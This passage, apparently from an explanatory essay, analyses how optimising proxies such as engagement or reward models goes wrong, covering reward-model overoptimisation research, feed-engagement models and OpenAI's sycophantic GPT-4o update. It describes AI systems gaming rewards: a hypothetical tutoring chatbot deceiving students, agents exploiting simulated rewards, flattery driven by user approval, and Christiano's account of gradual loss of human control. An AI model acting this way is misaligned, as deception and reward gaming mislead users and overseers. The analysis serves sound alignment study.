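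This might do little harm if the minimum is tolerable. Theorem 2 gives the condition for a severe loss. Ignoring the minimums, the states that fit the budget and are worth at least *u* must form a compact set for every level of utility *u*. Roughly, this means that going far enough in any direction either breaks the budget or lowers utility below *u*. If the condition holds, then for any incomplete proxy and any *u*, however low, the robot ends up at *u* or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary for this guarantee.

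The condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. If true utility were a + b + c, with a budget of a + b + c = 9, the robot could take everything from *c* and the total would still be 9. The loss appears when each additional unit of a good adds less utility than the one before.

In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom reached a related result about employees. They analysed a worker who divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one it can't. If the two tasks compete for effort, a bonus for the measured task draws effort away from the other, so the best bonus may be small, or even zero, however accurate the measure is. In their example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores spend less time encouraging pupils' curiosity. Baker's bonus formula leaves this effect out because it assumes that effort on one task doesn't make effort on another harder.

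### A worked example

Suppose the tutoring chatbot has three attributes: how enjoyable its lessons are (*a*), how well it reminds students to practise (*b*) and how honest it is with them (*c*). The company has nine units of effort to divide, so a + b + c = 9. Let

true utility = ln(1 + a) + ln(1 + b) + ln(1 + c),

proxy = ln(1 + a) + ln(1 + b).

The logarithms produce diminishing returns. When *c* is negative, the chatbot deceives students, which frees effort for other things. For example, a student who wrongly believes that cancelling means losing a certificate will stay even if the lessons don't improve.

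| Honesty (*c*) | *a* and *b*, each | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1 | 1.39 | 3.47 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.77 | 4.16 |
| 0 | 4.5 | 3.41 | 3.41 |
| −0.5 | 4.75 | 3.50 | 2.81 |
| −0.9 | 4.95 | 3.57 | 1.26 |
| −0.99 | 4.995 | 3.58 | −1.02 |

For a company that starts in the first row, moving to an equal split raises both the proxy and true utility. From there to *c* = 0, the proxy gains 0.64 and true utility loses 0.75. Between *c* = 0 and *c* = −0.99, the proxy gains only another 0.17, which would appear on a dashboard as a 5% improvement, while true utility loses 4.43. By the last row, taking a little more from honesty raises the proxy by about 0.17 per unit and reduces honesty's contribution to true utility by 100 per unit. The proxy can never exceed 3.584, but true utility falls without limit as *c* approaches −1.

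Stronger optimisation moves the company down the table, and new options add rows at the bottom. A chatbot that can't discuss subscriptions can't lie about them, so its *c* might stop at 0. If the company then lets it handle cancellations, the same proxy with the same weights can lead to −0.99.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommendation feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. True utility is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best feed scores 5 on each, for a total of 20. If the designers reward only the sum of revenue and engagement quality, each of these rises to about 7.1, the other two fall to zero, and the total drops to 14.1. The other two fall no further because a negative value, once squared, uses up as much of the limit as a positive one. Strictly, this breaks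 the theorem's assumption that raising any attribute always uses up more of the limit. If the feed could earn more revenue by making the community miserable, well-being would fall below zero.

### An objection to the budget model

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth accepts Theorem 1 but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for deciding when a proxy fails. Neth considers it too weak because Theorem 2 guarantees a loss only if an omitted attribute can fall far enough, which it may not be able to do. Neth also considers it too strong because it excludes every utility function with a lowest possible value, and a proxy can surely fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

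Both complaints are valid in the tutoring example. If the company starts with *a* and *b* at 0.5 and *c* at 8, its true utility is 3.01. If *c* can't go below 0, maximising the proxy raises true utility to 3.41, which is better than before but well short of the possible 4.16. Maximising the proxy leaves the company worse off than at the start only if *c* can fall below about −0.37. For the second complaint, the function 1/(1 + e^(−U)) maps true utility onto a scale from 0 to 1 without changing the order of the states. On this scale, the equal split scores 0.98 and the last row of the table scores 0.26. The proxy has still failed badly, but Theorem 2 can't apply because no state can score below 0.

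Neth proposes a replacement called Actual Balance. It requires that some omitted attribute is now above its minimum, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present one. If both conditions hold, maximising the proxy leaves the company worse off than doing nothing. With a minimum of 0 for *c*, the best state without honesty is worth 3.41, so Actual Balance correctly holds for a company starting at the equal split and correctly fails for the one starting at 3.01.

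Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, because Theorem 1 already shows that the proxy drives omitted attributes to their minimum, and the new condition adds that this would be worse than today. But the company can still use the condition to ask whether any improvement in the chatbot's lessons would make up for it becoming as dishonest as it could be. If not, the company has reason to worry, even if it can't put a number on honesty. Neth also points out that these results concern the long run and that the model doesn't show how quickly the loss arrives.

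The budget model is also limited because real proxies seldom leave an attribute out completely. Profit reflects honesty a little, since some students discover the deception and demand refunds. If the company adds 0.1 × ln(1 + *c*) to the proxy, the chatbot stops at *c* = −0.43, where true utility is 2.93, even if *c* could go much lower. With a weight of 0.01, it stops at −0.94, where true utility is 0.76. So even a weak penalty limits the damage, as long as it keeps growing as honesty gets worse. If refunds had a ceiling, the chatbot could reach it and then become less honest without any further penalty.

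### Measured curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far a company can optimise a language model against a reward model before the results get worse. Because human ratings would have cost too much, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's choices between pairs of replies, optimised a language model against the smaller models' scores, and checked the results with the gold model.

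They used two methods of optimisation: reinforcement learning and best-of-*n* sampling, which is Chai's method of sending the highest-scoring of *n* drafts. For both, they measured how far the system's replies had moved from their starting point by *d*, the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence. The average gold score, counted from zero at the start, followed these formulas:

best-of-*n*: R(d) = d × (α − β × d),

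reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d).

Here α describes the early improvement and β how quickly the reward model's errors overtake it. Both values differ between the methods. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows slowly with the number of drafts. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, choosing the best of about 150 drafts would give the highest gold score, and choosing the best of 24 million would give a reply no better, on average, than the first draft. Chai's four drafts give a *d* of only about 0.8, which may be one reason its experiments showed no such decline.

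Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 drafts, and it held when they then ran an experiment with up to 60,000. They attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces replies unlike any the reward model has seen. Regressional Goodhart with well-behaved noise could not make the score fall. Larger reward models and more training data both led to better gold scores.

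The same pattern appears in methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula fits these methods well, with quality measured by GPT-4's judgement of the replies.

The newest measurements show that the benefit of more data grows very slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest reachable gold score grew roughly with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only about 40%, and doubling √log M would mean raising M to the fourth power. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the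 variation when the labels were exact, and about 95% to 96% with realistic noise added. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well in several settings, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula.

Aouad and colleagues also prove a limit for a simplified model in which the values of replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL divergence the company allows, and *p* is the chance that a given reply is relevant to a prompt. Once K passes the second term, further optimisation can't raise this limit, because the comparisons contain no more information to use. The experiments selected or reweighted existing replies instead of training the chatbot, and used no human raters.

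A better evaluator model may not solve the problem either. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that evaluators that reason more are not necessarily harder to over-optimise against.

These curves describe the gap between a reward model and the source of its labels. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't cover a further gap, between the labels and what people actually intend. For a company that trains on clicks, this second gap is the larger problem. A billion more clicks would help the tutoring company predict clicks, but it still wouldn't know which of them came from students who were learning.

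### When large errors are common

How much harm strong optimisation does depends on how often the proxy is badly wrong. Suppose a reply's score is its true value plus an independent error, and the value and the error each follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected value of a reply is then half its score. Now suppose one reply in a thousand is of a kind absent from the reward model's training data, and the error for these replies has a standard deviation of 10.

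| Score | Expected value, ordinary errors only | Expected value, with occasional large errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.99 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 1.56 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 0.10 |

The reward model makes large errors on only 0.1% of replies. Nearly all replies that score 4 are ordinary ones, so a little selection wouldn't reveal the problem. But an ordinary reply is so unlikely to score 8 that nearly every reply with that score is the result of a large error. A company that picked replies scoring 10 over replies scoring 4 would lose almost all its gains.

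A distribution is heavy-tailed when very large values are more common than any exponential curve would allow. The errors in the table are not that extreme. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when training penalises a system for moving away from its starting point, a common precaution. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true utility. If they are heavy-tailed, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original model. The reward models they tested seemed to have light-tailed errors, but they warn that future rewards may not, since heavy tails are common in real-world data. Minutes of use and revenue could plausibly have heavy-tailed errors, because a few very heavy users or big spenders can account for much of the total.

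Even if independent errors are heavy-tailed, they only bring the company back to where it started. For optimisation to do harm, as in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong form of Goodhart's law, the largest errors must also tend to fall on harmful outputs. The budget model gives one reason to expect this. In the tutoring example, the proxy exceeds true utility by −ln(1 + c), and this gap is largest when the chatbot is most dishonest.

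### Options that nobody considered

A system gains options when its developers connect it to new tools or when it becomes able to carry out plans that were already open to it. If the tutoring chatbot sends a student five messages in a row and chooses each from ten kinds, it has 100,000 possible sequences. With a hundred kinds, it has ten billion. The company's staff might review a few hundred sequences before choosing a reward, and training could then favour one that nobody had reviewed.

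A system doesn't need to be very intelligent to find such an option. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, a collection of anecdotes by Lehman and colleagues, describes a program that evolved to play five-in-a-row on an infinite board. It won by requesting moves so far away that the opposing program crashed. The programmer had rewarded winning and had not anticipated this way of winning.

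Greater capability can still lead to worse results. In a 2022 study of simulated tasks, Pan and colleagues found that more capable systems often earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In a traffic simulation that again rewarded average speed, a smaller network let its car merge onto the highway, while a larger one stopped the car before it merged. Some of these changes in behaviour appeared suddenly as capability increased, so tests of the weaker systems would have given little warning.

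The evidence from language models is less alarming. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) contrasts the finding about capable agents with the weak effect of model size measured by Gao and colleagues. Their 1.2-billion and 6-billion-parameter models reached their highest gold scores after almost the same amount of optimisation, and ended with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. With methods that train directly on preferences, a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter model.

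These findings may be compatible. A larger language model in these experiments could write better replies but do nothing else, and the gold model scored only text, whereas the car could change what happened on the road. If this explains the difference, the language model results are a poor guide to a chatbot that can also send emails, change prices and handle cancellations. Gao and colleagues warn that their curves may no longer hold once systems are capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

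In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) compare two robots, neither of which has any information about what its designer wants. A robot controlled by a random, untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random function of its camera images would rearrange the world to suit that function, probably with terrible results. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, outcome-based proxy tends to behave like the second robot, unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about what its designer wants. The tutoring reward contains very little of this information, because it has only two quantities and two weights.

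Under their conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and also produces valuable results, which matches the rise and fall in the measured curves. But their agent finds the best possible policy for a proxy that never changes, while today's chatbots are far from perfect maximisers and companies often revise the rewards. The result is a warning about where greater capability could lead if companies stopped revising them.

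### Christiano's extrapolation to the economy

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, applied similar reasoning to society as a whole in "You get what you measure", the first part of his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. Trial and error works well for goals that people can measure, such as persuading someone, and much less well for goals that are harder to measure, such as helping that person find out what is true. Machine learning makes trial and error far more powerful, so Christiano expects it to favour measurable goals.

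In his account, proxies such as profit benefit people at first. Later, companies increasingly earn profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. People notice some of the problems and improve the measures, but the system eventually becomes too complex for them to correct, and they gradually lose control of it without any single disaster.

This is an extrapolation, and Christiano offers no measurements. Later experiments support one step of his argument, that enough optimisation against a learned proxy can make the results worse. They don't show that this will happen across an economy, where customers can leave, competitors can expose bad products and courts can impose penalties. His argument depends on these checks failing to keep up as optimisation gets stronger. That could happen if AI systems made customers worse at judging quality, but customers can use AI too. If a student's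 own assistant can expose a false claim about certificates as quickly as the tutoring chatbot can invent one, deception may never become the more profitable choice.

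## When time spent stops measuring what users value

A student may regret watching a feed of enjoyable videos even if an assistant that catches false claims would find none in it. A company that only wants its users to be happy can produce such a feed if it judges their happiness by how long they stay. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a company that wants its users to be as well off as possible but can see only what they do. The paper compares the company to a party host who sees that a guest has finished a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away.

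### Impulse and reflection in one user

Suppose the teaching company adds a feed of short Spanish videos to its app. In the model, if the video a student has just watched appeals to the impulsive part of her, system 1, she goes on to the next one without considering whether to stop. Otherwise, the reflective part of her, system 2, decides whether to continue. System 2 also decides whether she opens the feed, taking into account the videos she will end up watching on impulse.

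Four quantities describe the feed and the student:

- *p* is the probability that a video appeals to impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the "moreishness" of the content.
- *q* is the probability, after each video, that system 2 is still interested. They call this the content's "span".
- *v* is the average value of a video to system 2 while its interest lasts.
- *W* is the value of whatever else she could have done in the time one video takes.

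Her visit has two phases. While her interest lasts, each video leaves her better off by v − W, and this phase takes 1/(1 − q) videos on average. After that, the videos are worth nothing to her, but she can't leave until one of them fails to appeal to impulse. She watches another p/(1 − p) videos on average, and each costs her W. The expected length of her session, E[T], and her expected utility, E[S], are therefore

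E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the second formula gives a negative number, she doesn't open the feed, and both her session length and her utility are zero.

When *p* = 0 and the value of the videos is fixed, only a higher *q* can lengthen the session, and a higher *q* also makes the student better off. A company that believed its users never acted on impulse would therefore have good reason to maximise time spent. It would be inferring what people want from what they choose, which economists call revealed preference.

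### The longest session is worth nothing

Let W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.8, and suppose the company can change only how moreish the videos are.

| *p* | Expected videos per visit | Videos after her interest has ended | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 9 | 1 |
| 10/11 | 15 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 | 0 |

The company sees only the second column. Each step down that column to p = 10/11 looks like an improvement, and then the student quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the company can vary only *p*, the setting with the longest sessions always gives the user a utility of exactly zero. As long as she gets something out of a visit, the company can make the videos a little more moreish and keep her longer. The model would explain why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest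 users.

The company couldn't tell from an A/B test of session length whether a change helped or hurt users. Raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 lengthens the visit by 20%, from five videos to six, but lowers utility from 10 to 9. Keeping *p* at 0 and making the videos interesting for longer, by raising *q* from 0.8 to 5/6, lengthens the visit by the same amount but raises utility to 12.

Moreish videos can also be more enjoyable on reflection, as a funny grammar lesson is. Suppose v = 3 + p, so that each increase in moreishness brings an equal increase in value. The student is then best off at a *p* of about 0.55, where she watches 6.2 videos and gets a utility of 11.5, compared with 10 at p = 0. Up to this point, her utility rises with session length. But a company that maximises session length would raise *p* to about 0.94, where she watches almost 20 videos and her utility falls to zero.

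### Two ways for time and value to part

The company's possible feeds form a set of combinations (p, q, v). Within it, let ω_S be the feed that gives the user the highest utility and ω_T the feed that holds her longest while still being worth opening. Theorem 4.1 covers every case in which the two really differ, so that ω_T has longer sessions and lower utility than ω_S. At least one of these must then be true:

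- p_T > p_S, meaning that the feed with the longest sessions is more moreish.
- q_T > q_S and v_T < v_S, meaning that it holds the user's interest for longer but gives her less value per item.

The second case involves no impulse, so p = 0 throughout. Say the company can explain the Spanish subjunctive in a feed with v = 3 and q = 0.8, or spread the same explanation over a padded series with v = 1.5 and q = 0.9. The padded series doubles the session from five videos to ten and halves the student's utility from 10 to 5. Her decision to keep watching is sensible at every step because she still hasn't learned what she came for. The users who had to search again during the Bing bug were in much the same position.

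Theorem 4.2 gives conditions under which maximising time is nearly the best a company can do. No feed may be very moreish, and all feeds must offer roughly equal value per item. In symbols, if p ≤ α and |v − v₀| < β for every possible feed, then

E[S(ω_T)] ≥ E[S(ω_S)] − 2β × E[T(ω_S)] − α(v₀ + β)/(1 − α).

Suppose *p* never exceeds 0.05, every video's value is within 0.1 of 3, and the best feed holds the student for five videos. A company that maximises session length then gives up at most 1.0 + 0.16 = 1.16 units of a utility of about 10. If *p* could go as high as 0.9, the 0.16 would become 27.9, so the theorem would guarantee nothing. Whether time spent is a good proxy therefore depends on the range of content the company can choose from, which is enormous for recommendation feeds.

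### How a company could find out

The company can't observe *p*, *q* or *v*, but it can ask some students how worthwhile their session was. Theorem 5.1 describes how their answers should vary with session length. Let E[S | T = t] be the average utility of sessions that lasted *t* videos.

- If q = p, it rises with *t* exactly when v > 2W.
- If q > p, it rises from some length onwards, and it rises at every length if v > 2W.
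- If q < p, it falls from some length onwards, and it falls at every length if v < 2W.

When q = p, about half of the videos in a long session came after the student's interest had ended. An additional video then adds v/2 in value on average and subtracts W, so the dividing line is v = 2W. A very long session is probably due to her interest when q > p, and to her being unable to stop when q < p.

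The next table uses the earlier example, again with W = 1, v = 3 and q = 0.8.

| Videos in the session | Average utility when *p* = 0.5 | Average utility when *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 15.3 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 35.0 | 0.7 |
| 30 | 55.0 | −5.7 |

Up to about nine videos, satisfaction rises with session length in both feeds, so a company that surveyed only typical sessions, and not long ones, might miss the problem. The theorem also assumes that the students in the survey all have the same *p*, *q* and *v*. If the longest sessions came mostly from keen students, satisfaction in the pooled answers could rise with length even though each student regretted her own longest sessions.

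The company could also ask students how long they had meant to stay. In the model, the average student means to watch 1/(1 − q) videos, so the company can estimate *p* from the number watched beyond that. This excess is useful to measure but would be a poor target, because people who never open the feed watch no unintended videos. In the funny grammar lessons example, even the best feed for the student includes about 1.2 videos that she did not mean to watch.

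Design changes can also help show whether people are staying on impulse. In the model, a reminder to take a break is like a video that has no value and no appeal to impulse but leaves the student's interest intact. Suppose such reminders make up a tenth of a feed that otherwise has p = 0.9. Kleinberg and colleagues show that mixing content averages its parameters, which here gives p = 0.81, q = 0.82 and v = 2.7. Expected length falls from 14 items to 9.8, while utility rises from 1 to 5.2. In a feed with p = 0, the same reminders would leave the length almost unchanged and lower the student's utility by about half a unit. So if reminders cut use sharply, people were probably staying on impulse. Autoplay provides the opposite test because it makes the reflective part less likely to regain control.

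Feeds that offer a choice of what to watch next have a related problem. If each thumbnail has a 20% chance of tempting the student, the chance that at least one does is 49% with three and 89% with ten. More options help her find something good but make her less likely to stop and think. A company that maximises time will usually show more options than is best for her, although Kleinberg and colleagues construct a case in which it shows fewer.

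The number of users is another signal. Suppose three students have different alternatives to the feed, worth 0.5, 1 and 1.5 per video. At p = 0.5, all three visit, and each watches six videos on average. At p = 0.9, the student with the best alternative leaves, and the other two watch 14 each on average. Total viewing rises from 18 videos to 28, but a third of the users are gone. In this model, the size of the userbase, which the tutoring company includes in its reward, is a better guide to students' welfare than time spent, although it doesn't reflect the losses of the two who stay.

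### Creators respond to the ranking

So far the company has chosen from a fixed supply of videos, but on most platforms other people make the content, and they learn what gets ranked highly. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) analyses a game in which each creator decides how much to invest in quality and how much to use tricks such as misleading headlines. Tricks raise engagement with less investment than quality does, but they make a post less valuable to users, while quality makes it more valuable. Users skip any post that would leave them worse off than doing something else.

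The better a post is, the more tricks, such as misleading headlines, its creator can use before people decide it isn't worth reading. Immorlica and colleagues prove that, in their model, quality and tricks rise together when every creator is responding as well as possible to the others, and they found the same correlation in a set of Twitter data. A company therefore can't assume that its best content is free of manipulation.

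In a simplified version of the game, a post with no effort behind it is worth 1 to a user. Each unit of quality adds 1, while each unit of tricks subtracts 1 and takes the creator almost no effort. If the platform recommends posts at random, creators gain nothing from quality or tricks, and users get 1. If it ranks by engagement, a creator who adds two units of quality can also add three units of tricks before users leave, and probably will, because a rival who did would rank higher. The posts are then higher in quality but worth 0 to users. Immorlica and colleagues prove in their fuller model that ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations.

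They also found that making tricks harder to use can lower the average quality of what people consume, probably because creators who use fewer tricks need less quality to make up for the tricks. And once creators have adapted, ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality. An A/B test could easily miss this second effect, because changing the ranking for 1% of users gives creators little reason to change what they make. The company therefore measures both rankings on content made for the old one.

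These results show what can happen in a stylised game, but they don't estimate what happens on real platforms. The game assumes that users can tell how good a post is before they open it, which misleading headlines are meant to prevent. It also compares engagement with a ranking by true quality, which Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge a real platform often can't observe.

### People who stay because others do

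In the Kleinberg model, a user leaves once the feed is worse than her alternative, so every user who stays gets something out of it. That conclusion depends on *W*, the value of the alternative, which may fall as other people join. If all of a student's friends talk about the videos, an evening without the videos is less pleasant than before.

Suppose the company makes the feed so moreish that *p* = 12/13. With *W* = 1, a visit would be worth −2, so she would stay away. If her friends' use of the feed lowers *W* to 0.8, the same visit is worth 1.4, so she watches 17 videos. She is still 2 units worse off than on an evening before the feed existed. Her visit increases both time spent and the number of users, even though she would rather the feed had never been made.

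*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) looked for this pattern among American college students. It calls a product a trap when its active users would prefer it not to exist. A later policy brief, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), describes the experiment, which had more than 1,000 participants. The researchers asked students how much money they would want in exchange for giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To give students a reason to answer truthfully, the researchers said they would later draw an offer at random and make it only to people whose answers implied they would accept. They then asked how much students would want, or would pay, if everyone taking part at their university gave up the app too. Negative numbers in the table mean that students would pay for everyone, including themselves,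 to give it up.

| Four weeks without the app | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user leaves | $55 | $47 |
| Only the user leaves, and the researchers ask other participants to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| All participants on campus leave (average for users) | −$24 | −$6 |
| All participants on campus leave (average including nonusers) | −$43 | −$9 |

Users want about $50 to give up Instagram or TikTok while others stay, so the apps are valuable by the usual measure. Yet the average user would pay for everyone to quit. Among users who wanted everyone to quit but kept using the app themselves, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok gave fear of missing out as their main reason. For comparison, only 5% of respondents preferred a world without a maps app, which has no social side.

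Users disagreed more than the averages show. In the question about money, 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the app's presence on campus. When the researchers asked whether people would prefer a world without the app, 33% of TikTok users and 57% of Instagram users said yes. The negative share was higher for TikTok on the first question and for Instagram on the second, so the size of the trap is uncertain, particularly for TikTok. A four-week break on one campus also differs from a world without the app, and Bursztyn and colleagues note that college students don't represent all users.

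If the finding holds more widely, the number of users is a less reliable check on whether time spent reflects what users value. A company could add features that make people feel more left out when they stay away, such as a list of friends who have already watched today's video. It could then gain users and lengthen sessions while making both its users and everyone else worse off. Users could leave at any time, but they would still feel left out because they couldn't make the others leave too.

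### How much use people would rather avoid

*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) summarises a 2020 experiment that provides the best measurement of the first problem, use that people themselves regret. The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook advertisements and installed an app that recorded how long participants used Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers on their phones.

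Some participants received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use of these apps over three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which suggests that use is partly a habit. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habits out of their model.

Other participants got a tool for setting their own daily limits, which took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to use it, but 89% did, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. They were also willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. This willingness to pay matters because economists have traditionally trusted what people choose over what they say. People may complain about their screen time because it sounds respectable, but they have less reason to pay for a limit on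 an activity they are happy with.

Using an economic model that combines the results, Allcott and colleagues estimate that people would use these apps 31% less, a reduction of 48 minutes a day, if they had no problems with self-control. But lack of self-control added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than a hundred minutes for 13%. A company that looked only at average use could not tell these groups apart, and a chatbot or feed that maximised total time could get a lot of extra time from the second group.

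When 31% of use is unwanted, people may lose a smaller share of the benefit. In the Kleinberg example with v = 3 and q = 0.8, unwanted videos make up 31% of the session when *p* is about 0.69. The student then watches 7.2 videos and has a utility of about 7.8, down from 10. The experiment suggests something similar. Allcott and colleagues put the loss from self-control problems at about $20 billion a year for all American social media users, while estimates of the total benefit to consumers run from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year for a single platform. However, these benefit estimates are standard consumer-surplus measures, which Bursztyn and colleagues argue leave out the harm to people who feel obliged to join.

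The effects on well-being were small too. The payments raised it by 0.09 standard deviations, mainly because people could concentrate better, and the limits had no statistically significant effect. In a 2025 study, Allcott and others found that giving up Facebook or Instagram for five more weeks improved a similar index by about 0.05 standard deviations. If the apps made most people miserable, giving them up should have helped more than this, unless the benefits take longer to appear.

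The problem could also be larger than 31%. The experiment took place before short videos spread across the major apps, and the estimate rises when the researchers reweight their sample to resemble the American population. On the other hand, they guided participants through setting their limits, and an unexplained button in a menu would probably have had less effect. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021), the original paper, also found that people are partly unaware of their own self-control problems. The users in the Kleinberg model know what to expect from the feed, which is why their utility never falls below zero. A student who believed *p* was 0.9 when it was really 0.95 would open the feed expecting a utility of 1 and end up with −9.

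### Experiments on ranking

Personalised ranking can still make people better off. The clearest evidence is a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, which Uğurel and Yabe (2026) describe in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*. Consumers gained substantially from personalised rankings compared with a uniform list of bestsellers, although some gained much more than others. Revealed preference should work fairly well for purchases, because people usually think before they pay.

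The evidence from social feeds is less favourable. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited Twitter's ranking algorithm in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it.

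Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spend more time on the site with the ranking algorithm than with a chronological feed. But users rated the tweets the algorithm chose only 0.06 standard deviations higher than those in the chronological feed, a weaker preference than we would expect if time spent measured value well. They rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's, and those tweets expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger.

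Asking people what they want has its own drawbacks. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by that user's stated preferences, which made the feed less hostile. But nearly all of the reduction came from removing attacks on the user's own political side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. A company that cares about public debate may not want to provide such a feed, even if users want it. The audit also covered only one point in time, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

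*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the study of 715 X users mentioned earlier, used a language model to identify the values that posts expressed. It measured how well these matched users' own values with a rank correlation, where 1 is a perfect match and −1 a complete reversal. The correlation was 0.30 for posts from the accounts people followed and −0.15 for the values that the algorithm amplified.

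People's likes and reposts correlated with their values (0.22 to 0.41), but their replies hardly did (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). Replies were only 6.8% of engagement, but in the code Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which people argue with posts they object to, the algorithm learns to show them more of the same, and they argue again. This would also explain why the mismatch was greater for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04). They have not tested the loop experimentally, and their data on personal engagement came from only 149 people. In a replication, the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

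More recent experiments make it less clear how much engagement a platform would lose by changing its ranking. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) discusses a field experiment that randomly gave active X users either the platform's ranked feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. The effect on engagement was small and not statistically significant. In the paper's own simulation, a chronological feed lowered reposts on average but raised them in about a third of the months. Twitter's internal tests had found a clear difference in time spent, so the result may depend on the measure, the period and the number of users.

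*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest experiment on alternative rankings, used a browser extension to change what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 American election. It randomly assigned participants to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives. One alternative moved up posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning, and another added news from reliable sources. Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between supporters of the two parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X.

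These changes in time spent are small, and the extension worked only on desktop computers. Still, they and later work on recommenders that aim for users' considered preferences suggest that a platform may be able to serve a social aim without losing much engagement. But Stray and colleagues found no effect on participants' well-being, and people reported slightly worse experiences with the alternative rankings than with the normal one. A company that judged the alternatives by active time alone would have adopted them on X and rejected them on Facebook, without learning in either case that its users liked them a little less.

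## Chatbots trained on approval and tested on return visits

A platform that measures only active time can't tell whether people liked what they saw, but a chatbot company can ask them. ChatGPT users, for example, can give a reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. These ratings seem to be a better guide to what people value than minutes of use, because the user has stopped to judge the reply, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. Researchers use the term *sycophancy* for a chatbot's agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, whose training reward had included these ratings. It was so sycophantic that the company withdrew it within days.

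### How OpenAI trained and launched the update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training. The reward combines signals for whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. OpenAI believes that a signal it calls primary, but does not describe, had been holding sycophancy in check.

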